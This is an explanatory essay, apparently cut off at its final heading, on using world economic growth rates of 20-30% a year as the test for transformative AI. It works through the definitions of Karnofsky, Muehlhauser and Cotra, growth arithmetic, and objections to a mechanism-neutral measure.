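# World economic growth as a measure of how transformative AI is

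## World output, growth rates and transformative AI

Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the value of all the final goods and services that the world produces in a year. Economists usually watch it for signs of boom or recession, but some researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) treat a very large rise in its growth rate, from about 3% a year to 20% or 30%, as the sign that AI has transformed the world. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes this usage to a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

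Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy wanted at least a rough date for it to help decide how much money should go to the risks of advanced AI and how much to other causes. According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, most people who meet the definition picture something far smaller than intended.

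### What world output includes

Statisticians build world output from national figures. A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the monetary value of the final goods and services it produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. "Final" means that the last user buys them. The price of a loaf already includes the cost of the flour, so adding the baker's flour separately would count it twice. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) explainer *Measuring GDP* describes three ways to calculate the total: adding up the value that each producer adds, what final users spend, or the incomes that production generates. In principle, all three give the same total, because whatever one person spends, another earns. Worldwide, exports and imports cancel, and the sum of every country's GDP is gross world product (GWP).

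The income route yields an identity that forecasters use constantly:

GWP = number of people × average income per person

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) studies a series of world output that runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first entry is $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, calculated as four million people times $400 a year each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. The last entry is about $74 trillion in the same prices, or about $9,600 for each of the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. Output therefore rose about 46,000-fold over twelve thousand years, the product of a roughly 1,900-fold rise in population and a 24-fold rise in average income.

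Small growth rates roughly add instead of multiplying. If population grows by 1% in a year and average income by 2%, output grows by 3.02%.

All of these figures are "real", meaning that they exclude the effect of changing prices. Suppose a country's output sells for $100 billion one year and $105 billion the next, while prices rise by 2%. Dividing 105 by 1.02 gives 102.9, so real growth is 2.9%. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that an economy can double by making twice as many phones and laptops or by making the same number twice as valuable.

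Comparing countries requires a second correction, because prices differ between them. A haircut, for example, costs more in New York than in Bishkek. Economists therefore convert national figures into international dollars, a notional currency. One international dollar should buy the same quantity and quality of goods in any country and any year, as Our World in Data explains in *Global GDP over the long run*. The IMF calculates world growth by averaging countries' growth rates, weighting each by the country's share of world output in international dollars.

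### Growth rates and doubling times

World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and in October 2026 the IMF forecast 3.1% for the year, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* had forecast 3.0%. These rates are close to the average since 1900, which Davidson puts at about 3% a year.

Annual percentages are hard to picture, so writers on long-run growth often convert them into doubling times. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at a given rate. An economy that grows at rate g multiplies by (1 + g) every year and by (1 + g)ⁿ over n years. Setting that expression equal to 2 and solving for n gives

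doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

At 3% this is 0.693 ÷ 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30% it is 0.693 ÷ 0.262, or about 2.6 years. (The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well at 3% but gives 2.3 years at 30%, which is too short.)

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | What 100 becomes after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 years | 103 |
| 3% | 23 years | 134 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 619 |
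| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

Davidson calls growth above 30% a year "explosive growth". At 30% a year, the world would become nearly fourteen times as rich in a decade, compared with about a third richer at 3%.

To picture life at that rate, Davidson suggests imagining ten years of progress in every year. Factories and households in Britain and the United States switched to electricity between about 1880 and 1950; at ten times the speed, the change would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken about four years at the faster rate. The tenfold figure is an average, so fundamental physics, for example, might advance no faster than it does now if other fields made up the difference.

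One year of 30% growth adds slightly less to world output than ten years of 3% growth, which add 34%. Population growth accounts for roughly one percentage point of today's 3%, so average income usually rises by about 2% a year. If population kept growing at that pace while output grew by 30%, average income would have to rise by almost 29% a year, about fourteen times its usual rate. A tenfold rise in output growth would therefore mean an even larger proportional rise in the growth of living standards, unless population growth also rose sharply.

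### Steady growth and accelerating growth

In the study of growth, a quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant, so that every doubling takes as long as the one before. Roodman gives the example of a virus whose carriers double in number every week. The absolute increase gets bigger each time, but the growth rate stays at 100% a week. Exponential growth need not be fast, though in everyday speech the word means very fast. An economy that grows at 3% a year forever grows exponentially, and so does one that grows at 30%.

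Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The table below compares two imaginary economies that start at the same size and the same 3% growth rate. Economy A keeps growing at 3%, while economy B's growth rate doubles each time its output doubles, from 3% to 6%, then 12%, then 24%.

| Output (start = 1) | Year in which A gets there | Year in which B gets there | B's growth rate on the way |
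|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 23 | 3% |
| 4 | 47 | 35 | 6% |
| 8 | 70 | 41 | 12% |
| 16 | 94 | 45 | 24% |

The two economies are indistinguishable for the first 23 years. Economy B then takes another 22 years to reach sixteen times its original size, while Economy A takes another 70.

In A, next year's output equals this year's output times (1 + g), where g is fixed. In a super-exponential economy, a term that grows with output can replace g. Davidson gives the example of next year's output being y(1 + ky), where y is this year's output and k is a constant. Growth is sub-exponential when its percentage rate falls over time. For example, an economy of 100 that adds 3 every year grows by 3% at first, but by only 1.5% once it reaches 200.

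World output has grown at a roughly steady rate since 1900, but over ten thousand years the rate has risen a great deal, according to the rough estimates available, so output does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. Davidson cites an early doubling time of around 3,000 years, while Roodman finds that output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about which of these two records is the better guide to the next few decades.

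### Labour, capital and total factor productivity

Economists explain output by what goes into it. Labour is the work people do, which statisticians measure in hours and often adjust for skill and experience. Capital is the stock of durable things used to produce output, such as machines, buildings and software. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

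In the simplest version, output equals TFP times some function of capital and labour. If TFP doubles while the workforce and its equipment stay the same, output doubles. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gives the example of an excavation company. A firm with better scheduling, better management or better-trained operators would get more done than a rival with the same number of excavators and hours of work, and so would have higher TFP.

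Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians calculate it as a remainder, using a method that BLS sets out in *Office of Productivity and Technology*:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose that output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and that capital earns 40% of all income. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.6. The remaining 1.2 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The calculation assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling both inputs would double output. If either assumption is wrong, the error ends up in the remainder, along with the effects of technology, management, economies of scale and everything else that statisticians did not measure. Many writers on AI, including Davidson, nevertheless use TFP growth and technological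 progress more or less interchangeably.

AI could affect growth through any of these three terms. A program that helps an engineer design a better turbine raises TFP, a data centre is capital, and a system that does the engineer's whole job is capital that does the work of labour. Most of the case for a large rise in growth depends on that last possibility.

### Output as a proxy

Roodman uses world output as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for humanity's capacity to innovate, and prefers it to population for that purpose. Forecasters who define transformative AI by growth also use output as a proxy, in their case for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

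GDP is a proxy that can change when nothing important has happened, or stay much the same when something has. According to the IMF, a loaf that a baker sells to a customer counts towards GDP, but if the baker makes an identical loaf for their own family, only the ingredients count. So if two bakers who have always fed their own households start selling each other their loaves, GDP rises even though nobody eats more bread. If they instead start baking extra bread for their families in the evenings, GDP hardly changes, despite the additional bread.

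The same errors can occur on a larger scale. According to ABC News, the IMF forecast in October that the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia would shrink in 2026, a year of war and disrupted oil shipments, and then grow by 6.3% in 2027. That is about twice the world's usual growth rate, but here it would mark a recovery. The opposite error is also possible, since AI might give governments vastly better surveillance, one of the possibilities Karnofsky raises, and change how people live without much change in what they produce.

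A threshold of 20% or 30% guards fairly well against false alarms, since world output has never grown at anything near that pace and an ordinary rebound would not reach it. But a high threshold also makes it more likely that transformative AI will go undetected. If AI raised annual growth from 3% to 10%, world output would double about every seven years, yet a forecaster using a 30% threshold would have to report that transformative AI had not arrived.

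Those who use the growth criterion anyway have three reasons, and each can be put as a question:

1. Does a measure of output really apply equally well to every kind of AI, whatever the system is like inside and however it comes to change the economy?
2. Do the long record of economic growth, and the models that economists have built to explain it, tell us anything reliable about when and how AI might speed growth up?
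3. Could an observer with ordinary economic statistics check whether the event has happened, and do so in time for the answer to be of use?

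## How a comparison with the industrial revolution became a growth rate

The growth criterion began as a comparison with the industrial revolution, without a specified growth rate. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers at Open Philanthropy turned it into a number that covered only part of what the original comparison had.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

As a grantmaker, Karnofsky wanted to know how large the effect of working on a given cause could be. For US policy, his organisation had discussed changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI he wanted a larger point of comparison, so he asked which developments in history had mattered most. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He thought it a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented, since new technologies and ideas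 seemed to have driven both revolutions and both had happened within about 10,000 years.

He conceded that this comparison left a great deal of room for judgment, and added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology, which people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
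- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, more than half of its wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

"Without their help" refers to what the AI could do. Human scientists might well keep working with it, and Karnofsky thought the two together could be even faster.

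Only the description of paid work contains a figure. The other two repeat the comparison that Karnofsky was trying to clarify. Observers could confirm the one about scientists only after opinion had settled on what caused the change. Karnofsky himself called the detailed definition "far from precise". He also said that neither definition strictly implied the other, though anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

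Karnofsky wanted a broader term than the existing ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence" greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. An AI could lack many human abilities and still count as transformative if it was good enough at a few important things, such as reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them.

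Because the definition required so little of the system itself, it depended almost entirely on the size of the system's effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found it far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. Among the definitions they collected, Allan Dafoe's referred to radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power", which is broader but no easier to measure. Gruetzemacher and other colleagues had proposed AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. That threshold measures how much work machines take over, but the resulting change in society could be large or small.

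### Muehlhauser's six measures

Muehlhauser set out in 2019 to show how large a change his organisation had in mind. He suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller, was part of the reason people misread the definition. So he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history:

- life expectancy at birth
- GDP per person
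- the share of people living in extreme poverty
- energy capture, meaning the energy each person obtains from food, fuel and other sources
- war-making capacity
- the share of people living in democracies

The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any that accompanied the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Muehlhauser left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history.

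The charts convey the intended scale well, but they include no threshold and no rule for combining the six lines into one verdict. If AI doubled life expectancy but left incomes unchanged, or made everyone rich while democracies disappeared, readers could still disagree about whether it had been transformative.

Muehlhauser also distinguished the moment when a transformation becomes more or less certain from the moment when it shows up in the data. He suggested that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. Similarly, AI developments in the next few decades might "lock in" a transformation that people would experience only later. Anyone who defines transformative AI by world output therefore has to specify which of the two moments they mean.

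### Cotra's definition

Ajeya Cotra's report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (2020), provided the growth rate. She circulated it as a draft while many of its estimates were still changing, and warned that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report uses the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation is needed to train a transformative model, and then estimates when a developer could afford it.

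She makes Karnofsky's comparison quantitative by defining transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that would be profitable.

"Software" can mean one program or a collection of them. The word also excludes other sources of growth. Cotra pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that anyone who only extends the historical growth curve might unknowingly be forecasting something else, such as humans who upload their minds to computers and run them faster. That growth might be just as fast, but it would not come from AI.

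The software also has to cause the acceleration, which may be hard to judge. Many things contributed to the industrial revolution, and many could contribute to the next acceleration. Suppose better software, cheaper energy and new institutions together raised growth tenfold, and growth would have stayed low if any one of them had been missing. Each could then arguably be called the cause, and Cotra's definition has no rule for deciding how much of the acceleration to attribute to each.

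"Tenfold" refers to the growth rate, not output. Cotra put current growth at 2–3% a year, which makes the threshold 20–30%. On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, she expressed the same idea in doubling times, saying that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. The two versions differ slightly, because an economy growing at 3% a year would have to grow at about 34%, not 30%, to cut its doubling time to a tenth.

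That discrepancy hardly matters, since Cotra herself called the 30% cut-off arbitrary when a reader asked whether smaller economic gains would come before transformative AI. She thought they probably would, and was willing to bet that growth would be around 10% a year at some point before it reached 30%. On that view, growth would rise gradually towards the threshold, and an economy growing at 25% would already be going through much the same change.

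The last part of the wording, "if people used it everywhere that using it would be profitable", makes the definition hypothetical. Suppose a program can do a bookkeeper's job for $5,000 a year and a bookkeeper costs $50,000. Applying the definition means imagining that every firm that would gain from the program buys it, even if the law forbids the purchase or the developer refuses to sell. Cotra told the Future of Life Institute that she pictured developers selling their systems in a free market. They might use the systems for military advantage instead, in which case the growth might never appear.

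Cotra therefore dates transformative AI by when the software exists, which is closer to Muehlhauser's moment of locking in than to the moment when the data change. The drawback is that an observer has to judge what would have happened in a freer market. If people did use the software wherever it was profitable, the effect would soon appear in the statistics, because even at 20% growth a year the world economy would more than double within four years.

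Davidson's one-line version of the definition, AI that raises world economic growth to about 20–30% a year, omits the condition. For example, if governments banned a system that could have done nearly all office work, transformative AI would have arrived by Cotra's wording but not by Davidson's.

The growth figure influenced Cotra's forecast less than its place in the definition suggests. She estimated the computation needed for a virtual worker that could do what a human can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply, and she judged that such a system would be enough to produce the acceleration. In a 2022 summary of her report, the research group Epoch AI suspected that she would have used the same biological comparisons if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently. Her central estimate, a 50% chance by about 2050, might therefore have been much the same with a growth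 threshold of 15%.

By 2022 she still used the tenfold figure but had brought that date forward to about 2040, mainly because she had come to think that less capable systems might be enough. AI that was very good at programming could speed up AI research, and that research would produce the systems that accelerated everything else.

### Why ten

Cotra took the multiple from the industrial revolution. By her figures, world output grew roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850.

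Davidson found a similar pattern over a longer period, using Roodman's series of world output. Growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each rate is ten times the one before, so the next would be 30%. The industrial revolution falls within the rise from 0.3% to 3%, so a further tenfold rise looks like another change of the same size.

World economic growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and about 500 years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the interval had shrunk by the same proportion again, growth would have reached 30% around 1940. It did not, so these three dates are better evidence for the size of such an increase than for its timing.

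The two sets of figures also disagree about how fast output grew before industry. A world that first exceeded 0.3% in 1400 does not fit easily with one that grew by 0.1% until 1700, though growth may have risen and fallen back, and all estimates for those centuries are rough. The multiple depends heavily on which figures one compares:

| Growth before | Growth after | Multiple | Same multiple applied to 3% |
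|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (before 1700) | 1% (after 1850) | 10 | 30% |
| 0.3% (around 1400) | 3% (after 1900) | 10 | 30% |
| 0.1% (before 1700) | 3% (after 1900) | 30 | 90% |
| 0.3% (around 1400) | 1% (after 1850) | 3.3 | 10% |

Cotra and Davidson both arrive at a factor of ten, which is a sensible round number within this range but not an exact measurement of the industrial revolution. Someone who preferred the last row could reasonably call growth of 10% a year another industrial revolution.

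### Why a rate and not a level of output

A level of output would have been simpler to state, but forecasters would have had to separate the increase caused by AI from the increase that was coming anyway. Suppose Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that makes the world ten times as rich as it is today. At 3% growth the world would get there in about 78 years even without such software, and at 30% it would take a little under nine. Over 78 years, AI might have caused none of the increase.

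Counting how many times output multiplies during a period does not help much either. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, one common dating of the industrial revolution. By the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, it more than tripled in the 25 years from 1940 to 1965. By this measure, the post-war boom would also count as an industrial revolution. Growth averaged about 1.4% a year in the first period and 4.5% in the second, a large difference but far short of tenfold.

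Absolute increases are even less comparable across history. In Roodman's series, 3% growth on 2019 output adds about $2.2 trillion in a year, roughly 1,400 times everything the world produced in 10,000 BCE. A percentage removes the effect of size, so forecasters can use it to compare a farming economy with an industrial one.

A growth rate also measures how fast the change would come, which matters to anyone trying to prepare. On the podcast AXRP, Cotra described the transition as intense and as something people might want to anticipate and make go better. At 30% a year, world output would nearly triple between one US presidential election and the next, and laws written at the start of the term would apply to a very different economy by the end.

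However, a growth rate alone doesn't specify how long the growth must last. One year at 30% followed by a return to 3% would leave the world about 26% richer than it would otherwise have been, a welcome gain but too little to mark a new era. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used whole doublings of output instead in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He called the arrival of powerful AI "slow" if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years requires growth to average about 19% a year over the whole period.

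### Economic evidence as a check on AI forecasts

Stating the claim in terms of output also helped Open Philanthropy because economic evidence could then count for or against it, even if the person making the argument knew nothing about AI. Davidson thought Cotra's probabilities, about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100, seemed high for such an extraordinary claim. He reasoned that if economic extrapolation gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, it would rule out explosive growth, and therefore transformative AI, this century.

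The condition about profitable use weakens the inference, because Cotra's kind of AI could exist without anyone seeing the growth. For any given date, and leaving aside a short delay while people adopt the software, the probabilities must satisfy

P(transformative AI) × P(people use it wherever profitable, given that it exists) ≤ P(tenfold growth)

Cotra gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. If there is an even chance that people would then use the software so widely, the probability of tenfold growth by 2100 must be at least 40%. By the same reasoning, an economist who gives such growth a 5% chance, and accepts the even chance of wide use, can give transformative AI at most a 10% chance. If wide use is unlikely, we can infer little about what AI will be able to do from even a firm forecast of slow growth.

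Economists' forecasts do seem to conflict with Cotra's. In the most recent comprehensive survey that Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%. Davidson gave the survey limited weight. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and the survey materials included growth rates for the twentieth century but nothing about the much longer acceleration before it or about advanced AI. The researchers also didn't ask them about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

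An average can also hide a late burst of growth. If the economy grew 2% a year for 75 years and then 30% a year for five, its average growth would be only 3.6% a year. That is well below the experts' ceiling, even though the last five years would count as explosive growth.

Davidson concluded that economics gave no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. He found explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and stagnation highly plausible too. In a later overview of forecasting methods on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky used this work to check whether AI forecasts stray too far from normal experience. The overview also includes an estimate based only on how long people have tried to build transformative AI without success and how much they have invested. It puts the chance of transformative AI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, well below Cotra's figures. Cotra told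 the Future of Life Institute that she valued such simple methods as a baseline, and that a wild disagreement with her conclusions would have been worth exploring.

### What the translation dropped

World output is GDP per person, one of Muehlhauser's six measures, multiplied by population. Under this measure, his other five (life expectancy, poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and democracy) count only to the extent that they change how much the world produces.

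Karnofsky's three descriptions fit the growth criterion to different degrees. AI that could replace scientists would meet it if its discoveries raised output fast enough. AI that could do most paid work might not, because Karnofsky allowed it to cost about as much as human workers, and a firm that replaces a worker with an equally expensive machine saves nothing. Growth would then accelerate only if firms added machines much faster than the human workforce grows, or if the machines made discoveries of their own.

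Growth in world output would capture little of AI's effect through surveillance and weapons. If AI allowed a few governments to read every message and follow every citizen, and they used it to end organised opposition permanently across most of the world, output could still grow at 3% a year. Karnofsky said that whether a leap in surveillance counted as transformative would depend on the details, and these details make a strong case that it would. The statistics would include what the governments spent on cameras, computers and staff, but a programme that grew from nothing to 1% of world output in a single year would add at most about one percentage point to that year's growth. Autonomous weapons could even reduce growth, if they led to a war that destroyed much of the world's capital.

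Cotra's condition about profitable use covers only some of these cases. If an army keeps for itself a system that could have automated most of the economy, the system still qualifies, because selling it freely would have raised growth tenfold. A system that is good only at surveillance or choosing targets does not qualify, because growth would stay far below the threshold however many customers bought it. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, either system would qualify if it became the main driver of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.

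## Why the measure does not depend on the kind of AI

The growth criterion is mechanism-neutral: it refers to an effect and leaves open what kind of AI produces it and by what route. The argument for defining transformative AI this way has three premises:

1. What matters about AI is how much it changes the world.
2. Several very different kinds of AI could change it as much as the industrial revolution did.
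3. Nobody can say reliably which kind will.

If all three are true, forecasters who define the event by one kind of AI may miss it. For example, if a group of programs that could only do research transformed the world first, a forecaster waiting for a machine with every human ability would not count it.

The claim about what matters is useful to a grantmaker deciding how much to spend on AI, but less useful for choosing projects. Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to cover AI with only a few superhuman abilities, partly because the risks and benefits of such AI might differ from those of a superintelligence. Different risks call for different precautions. For example, research on controlling a superintelligence might do little to stop a government from using AI to watch its citizens.

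The number of possible kinds affects the forecast itself. Karnofsky said in 2016 that his view of when transformative AI might arrive depended on there being many paths to it, not all of which involved reproducing most of what a human brain does. Suppose there are three paths and each has a 10% chance of success within twenty years. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

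1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A forecaster whose definition covers only one of the paths would report 10%. The gap shrinks if the paths depend on the same advances, and disappears if they all succeed or fail together.

Forecasters gain less from leaving the kind of AI open than they did in 2016, because they are more confident about which kind to expect. By 2020, Cotra was willing to base her forecast on a single large trained model, and Epoch AI pointed out that this approach resembled how developers already built their best systems.

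Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the definition should refer to some effect of AI. Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution is as neutral about the kind of AI as a growth rate is, and so would be a definition based on life expectancy. The case for using output in particular has to rest on the historical record and on whether observers can check the result.

### Definitions by ability

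Most other terms for powerful AI describe what a system can do. High-level machine intelligence, for example, means AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. To apply such a definition, people have to agree on which tasks count and how well the machine must do them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could require the machine to match people or exceed them, and to do so on all tasks, most tasks or just some. OpenAI's definition compares AI with human workers, but according to *Definitional Alignment Before Capability Alignment* (2026), it does not specify where an occupation begins and ends, how good the work must be, how much supervision the machine may have, or what the work may cost.

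These choices can change whether a system that everyone can already use counts as AGI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites researchers who argue that AGI is already here, but observes that transformative economic effects are yet to come. Two people who agree on every test score a model has achieved could still disagree about whether it is AGI, but they would readily agree that the world economy is growing by about 3% a year and not 30%.

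Disputes about minds are even harder to settle. Cotra recalled on AXRP that people would respond to talk of powerful AI by asking what would happen if it had no feelings or could not love. In 2016, Karnofsky set consciousness and emotions aside because a system could bring about major changes without either. Whether an AI can suffer may matter a great deal morally, but economists can measure growth without knowing the answer.

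One objection is that economic value is not a cognitive property. *Definitional Alignment Before Capability Alignment* raises it against definitions of AGI based on the labour market, which combine a claim about ability with the economics of using the system. A brilliant machine that costs more than the workers it could replace would fail such a test. This is a problem for definitions of AGI, since most people use the term for a kind of intelligence. The objection is weaker against transformative AI, because Karnofsky never intended the term to describe how a system thinks.

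Writers sometimes mix definitions based on ability with definitions based on effect. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI, a term for an ability, to $100 billion in profit, as *Pathways to AGI* recounts. *The Economics of p(doom)* and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) do the reverse. They define transformative AI, a term for an effect, as algorithms that let machines perform every economically valuable task better than people. By that definition, AI that did all the world's research but could not cut hair would not be transformative, even if its discoveries raised growth to 30%. Two forecasts of "transformative AI" may therefore be about different events.

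### Which AI gets the credit

Cotra's definition requires growth to be fast enough and software to be its cause. The four cases below all assume growth of 30% a year, so that only the cause is in doubt.

Cotra usually pictures a single general model, much more capable than GPT-3 (the language model that OpenAI released in 2020), with copies working throughout the economy. The measure is easiest to apply in this case because growth would return to about 3% without the model, so the extra growth can be attributed to it. The event also has a natural date, the day the developer finishes training.

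The researcher Eric Drexler has described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems do the work that others expect from one general system. Together, these systems could do half of economically useful work, which is the threshold used in the expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Because one general system could also meet this threshold, the survey has separate questions about narrow and broad systems.

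Suppose fifty narrow systems each add 0.54 percentage points to growth, together raising it from 3% to 30%. Removing any one of them would still leave growth at about 29.5%, so the collection is transformative even though no single system is. The collection has no obvious date of arrival. It is also unclear what belongs to it, since ordinary accounting software might be just as necessary to the boom as the newest AI.

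The narrow systems would also have to keep improving or spreading very quickly. Cotra guessed in the third part of her 2020 report that models trained on short, repetitive tasks could automate more than 5% of human labour, or make it much more efficient. Her examples include customer service, scheduling, copy-editing and tying knots in factories. If machines fully took over 5% of all labour, and the people they replaced found equally productive work, the total work done would rise by 5.3%. Output would eventually rise by about as much, which is less than two years of ordinary growth. This would have to happen about five times a year to produce annual growth of 30%.

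Cotra also considered AI that speeds up research on another technology much more than tenfold. People could then develop and deploy that technology within a couple of years, and the technology itself would raise growth tenfold. Her candidates included atomically precise manufacturing, which would build products by placing individual atoms, and whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer.

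Karnofsky's main example in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* is AI scientists, an idea he named PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He chose a particular route to transformation but didn't assume a particular design. PASTA could be one system or a collection in which some AIs might write papers, others might criticise blueprints, and "manager" AIs might assign work.

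If AI scientists invented an atomically precise factory in 2032 that human scientists would have invented in 2062, the boom would appear in manufacturing statistics, and most people might credit the factory. By Cotra's definition, the AI would still have caused the acceleration, because growth would otherwise have stayed low for another thirty years. But if human scientists had been only a year from the same invention, the AI would have brought the boom forward by just that year. Her definition does not include a minimum number of years.

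If cheap fusion power alone raised world economic growth to 30%, a forecaster who looked only at output would wrongly conclude that transformative AI had arrived. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo considered fusion, space mining and 3D printing, and thought it unlikely that any of them would accelerate the world economy in the next twenty years or so. He thought robots might, but only because of advances in AI, such as better machine vision and motor control. If he is right, very fast growth would be strong evidence of transformative AI. But his reasoning is about particular mechanisms, so a forecaster who relies on it is making the kind of judgment that a neutral definition was supposed to avoid.

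The most awkward example is brain emulation, because Cotra does not count growth from uploaded human minds as growth from AI. But if AI systems doing scientific research had invented the uploading, they would have caused the acceleration and would qualify as transformative. The uploaded minds and the growth could be identical in both cases. The measure is neutral between kinds of AI, but applying it still requires deciding which causes of growth count as AI.

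### Two routes to 30% growth

AI can raise growth by producing ideas or by producing goods and services. Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled both in 2019, as *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes in its survey of growth theory. Two very different booms can produce the same total growth, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that capital earns 40% of all income and labour earns 60%. "Effective labour" means the work people do plus the work of any digital workers that can do the same jobs. Rearranging the formula for total factor productivity (TFP) gives

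output growth = TFP growth + 0.4 × capital growth + 0.6 × effective labour growth

Suppose also that people invest enough for capital to grow as fast as output. Capital growth in the formula can then be replaced with output growth. Subtracting 0.4 × output growth from both sides and dividing by 0.6 gives

output growth = TFP growth ÷ 0.6 + effective labour growth

With TFP growth of 1.2% and labour growth of 1%, as in the earlier example, this gives 2% + 1% = 3%.

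In a research boom, AI scientists make so many discoveries that TFP grows by 18% a year, while effective labour stays the same. Output grows by 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30%. In a boom in digital workers, TFP grows by only 1% a year, slightly less than it does now, but companies run so many more copies of their AI that effective labour grows by 28.3%. Output grows by 1 ÷ 0.6 + 28.3, which is also 30%.

| | From TFP | From effective labour | From capital | Output growth |
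|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today | 1.2 points | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 3% |
| Research boom | 18 points | 0 points | 12 points | 30% |
| Digital workers | 1 point | 17 points | 12 points | 30% |

(The formula treats growth as continuous. If we compound the same figures once a year, the two booms come to about 32% and 30%.)

Both booms depend on investment. If capital still grew only 3% a year, output would grow by about 19% in either case. Tasks that AI cannot do might also hold growth back, so the calculation shows only that the two routes are equivalent, not that either is likely.

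Both cases meet the growth criterion, although life would be very different in each. After ten years of the boom in digital workers, effective labour would be twelve times its original size, so if the human workforce had not grown, machines would be doing eleven times as much work as people. In competitive markets, pay for a given amount of work would rise by less than 2% a year, because people would be competing with the machines. In the research boom, pay would rise by about 30% a year.

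Ordinary growth accounting might not show which boom was under way. A statistician who counted only human hours and kept using the old income shares would subtract 12 points for capital and nothing for labour, leaving TFP growth of 18% in both cases. The best clue would be human workers' share of income, which would fall sharply only in the boom in digital workers.

### Filan's objection

When Cotra explained her definition on AXRP in 2021, the host, Daniel Filan, noted that it did not specify what the program looked like or even what it did. He suggested this might be a problem for concreteness, or for "knowing what you're doing".

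Cotra replied that leaving these things open helped her isolate and communicate what she cared about. She could discuss the effects of AI without first settling whether it would be one unified program or something more spread out, as the industrial revolution was. She agreed that the lack of concreteness was a drawback, so she and her colleagues used more specific pictures when they thought about strategy. They often imagined one deep learning model (a large neural network trained on data), or a cluster of similar models, that automated enough tasks to accelerate growth.

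Her reply works for communication, but she largely concedes Filan's point about planning. A developer can test whether a new model writes working code, but cannot test in the laboratory whether it will make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Cotra also said that if transformative AI might be only ten or twenty years away, Open Philanthropy could make more specific bets, because it might already know which institutions would build the AI and what designs they would use. The definition does not supply the mechanism on which those bets depend.

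### How forecasting brings a mechanism back in

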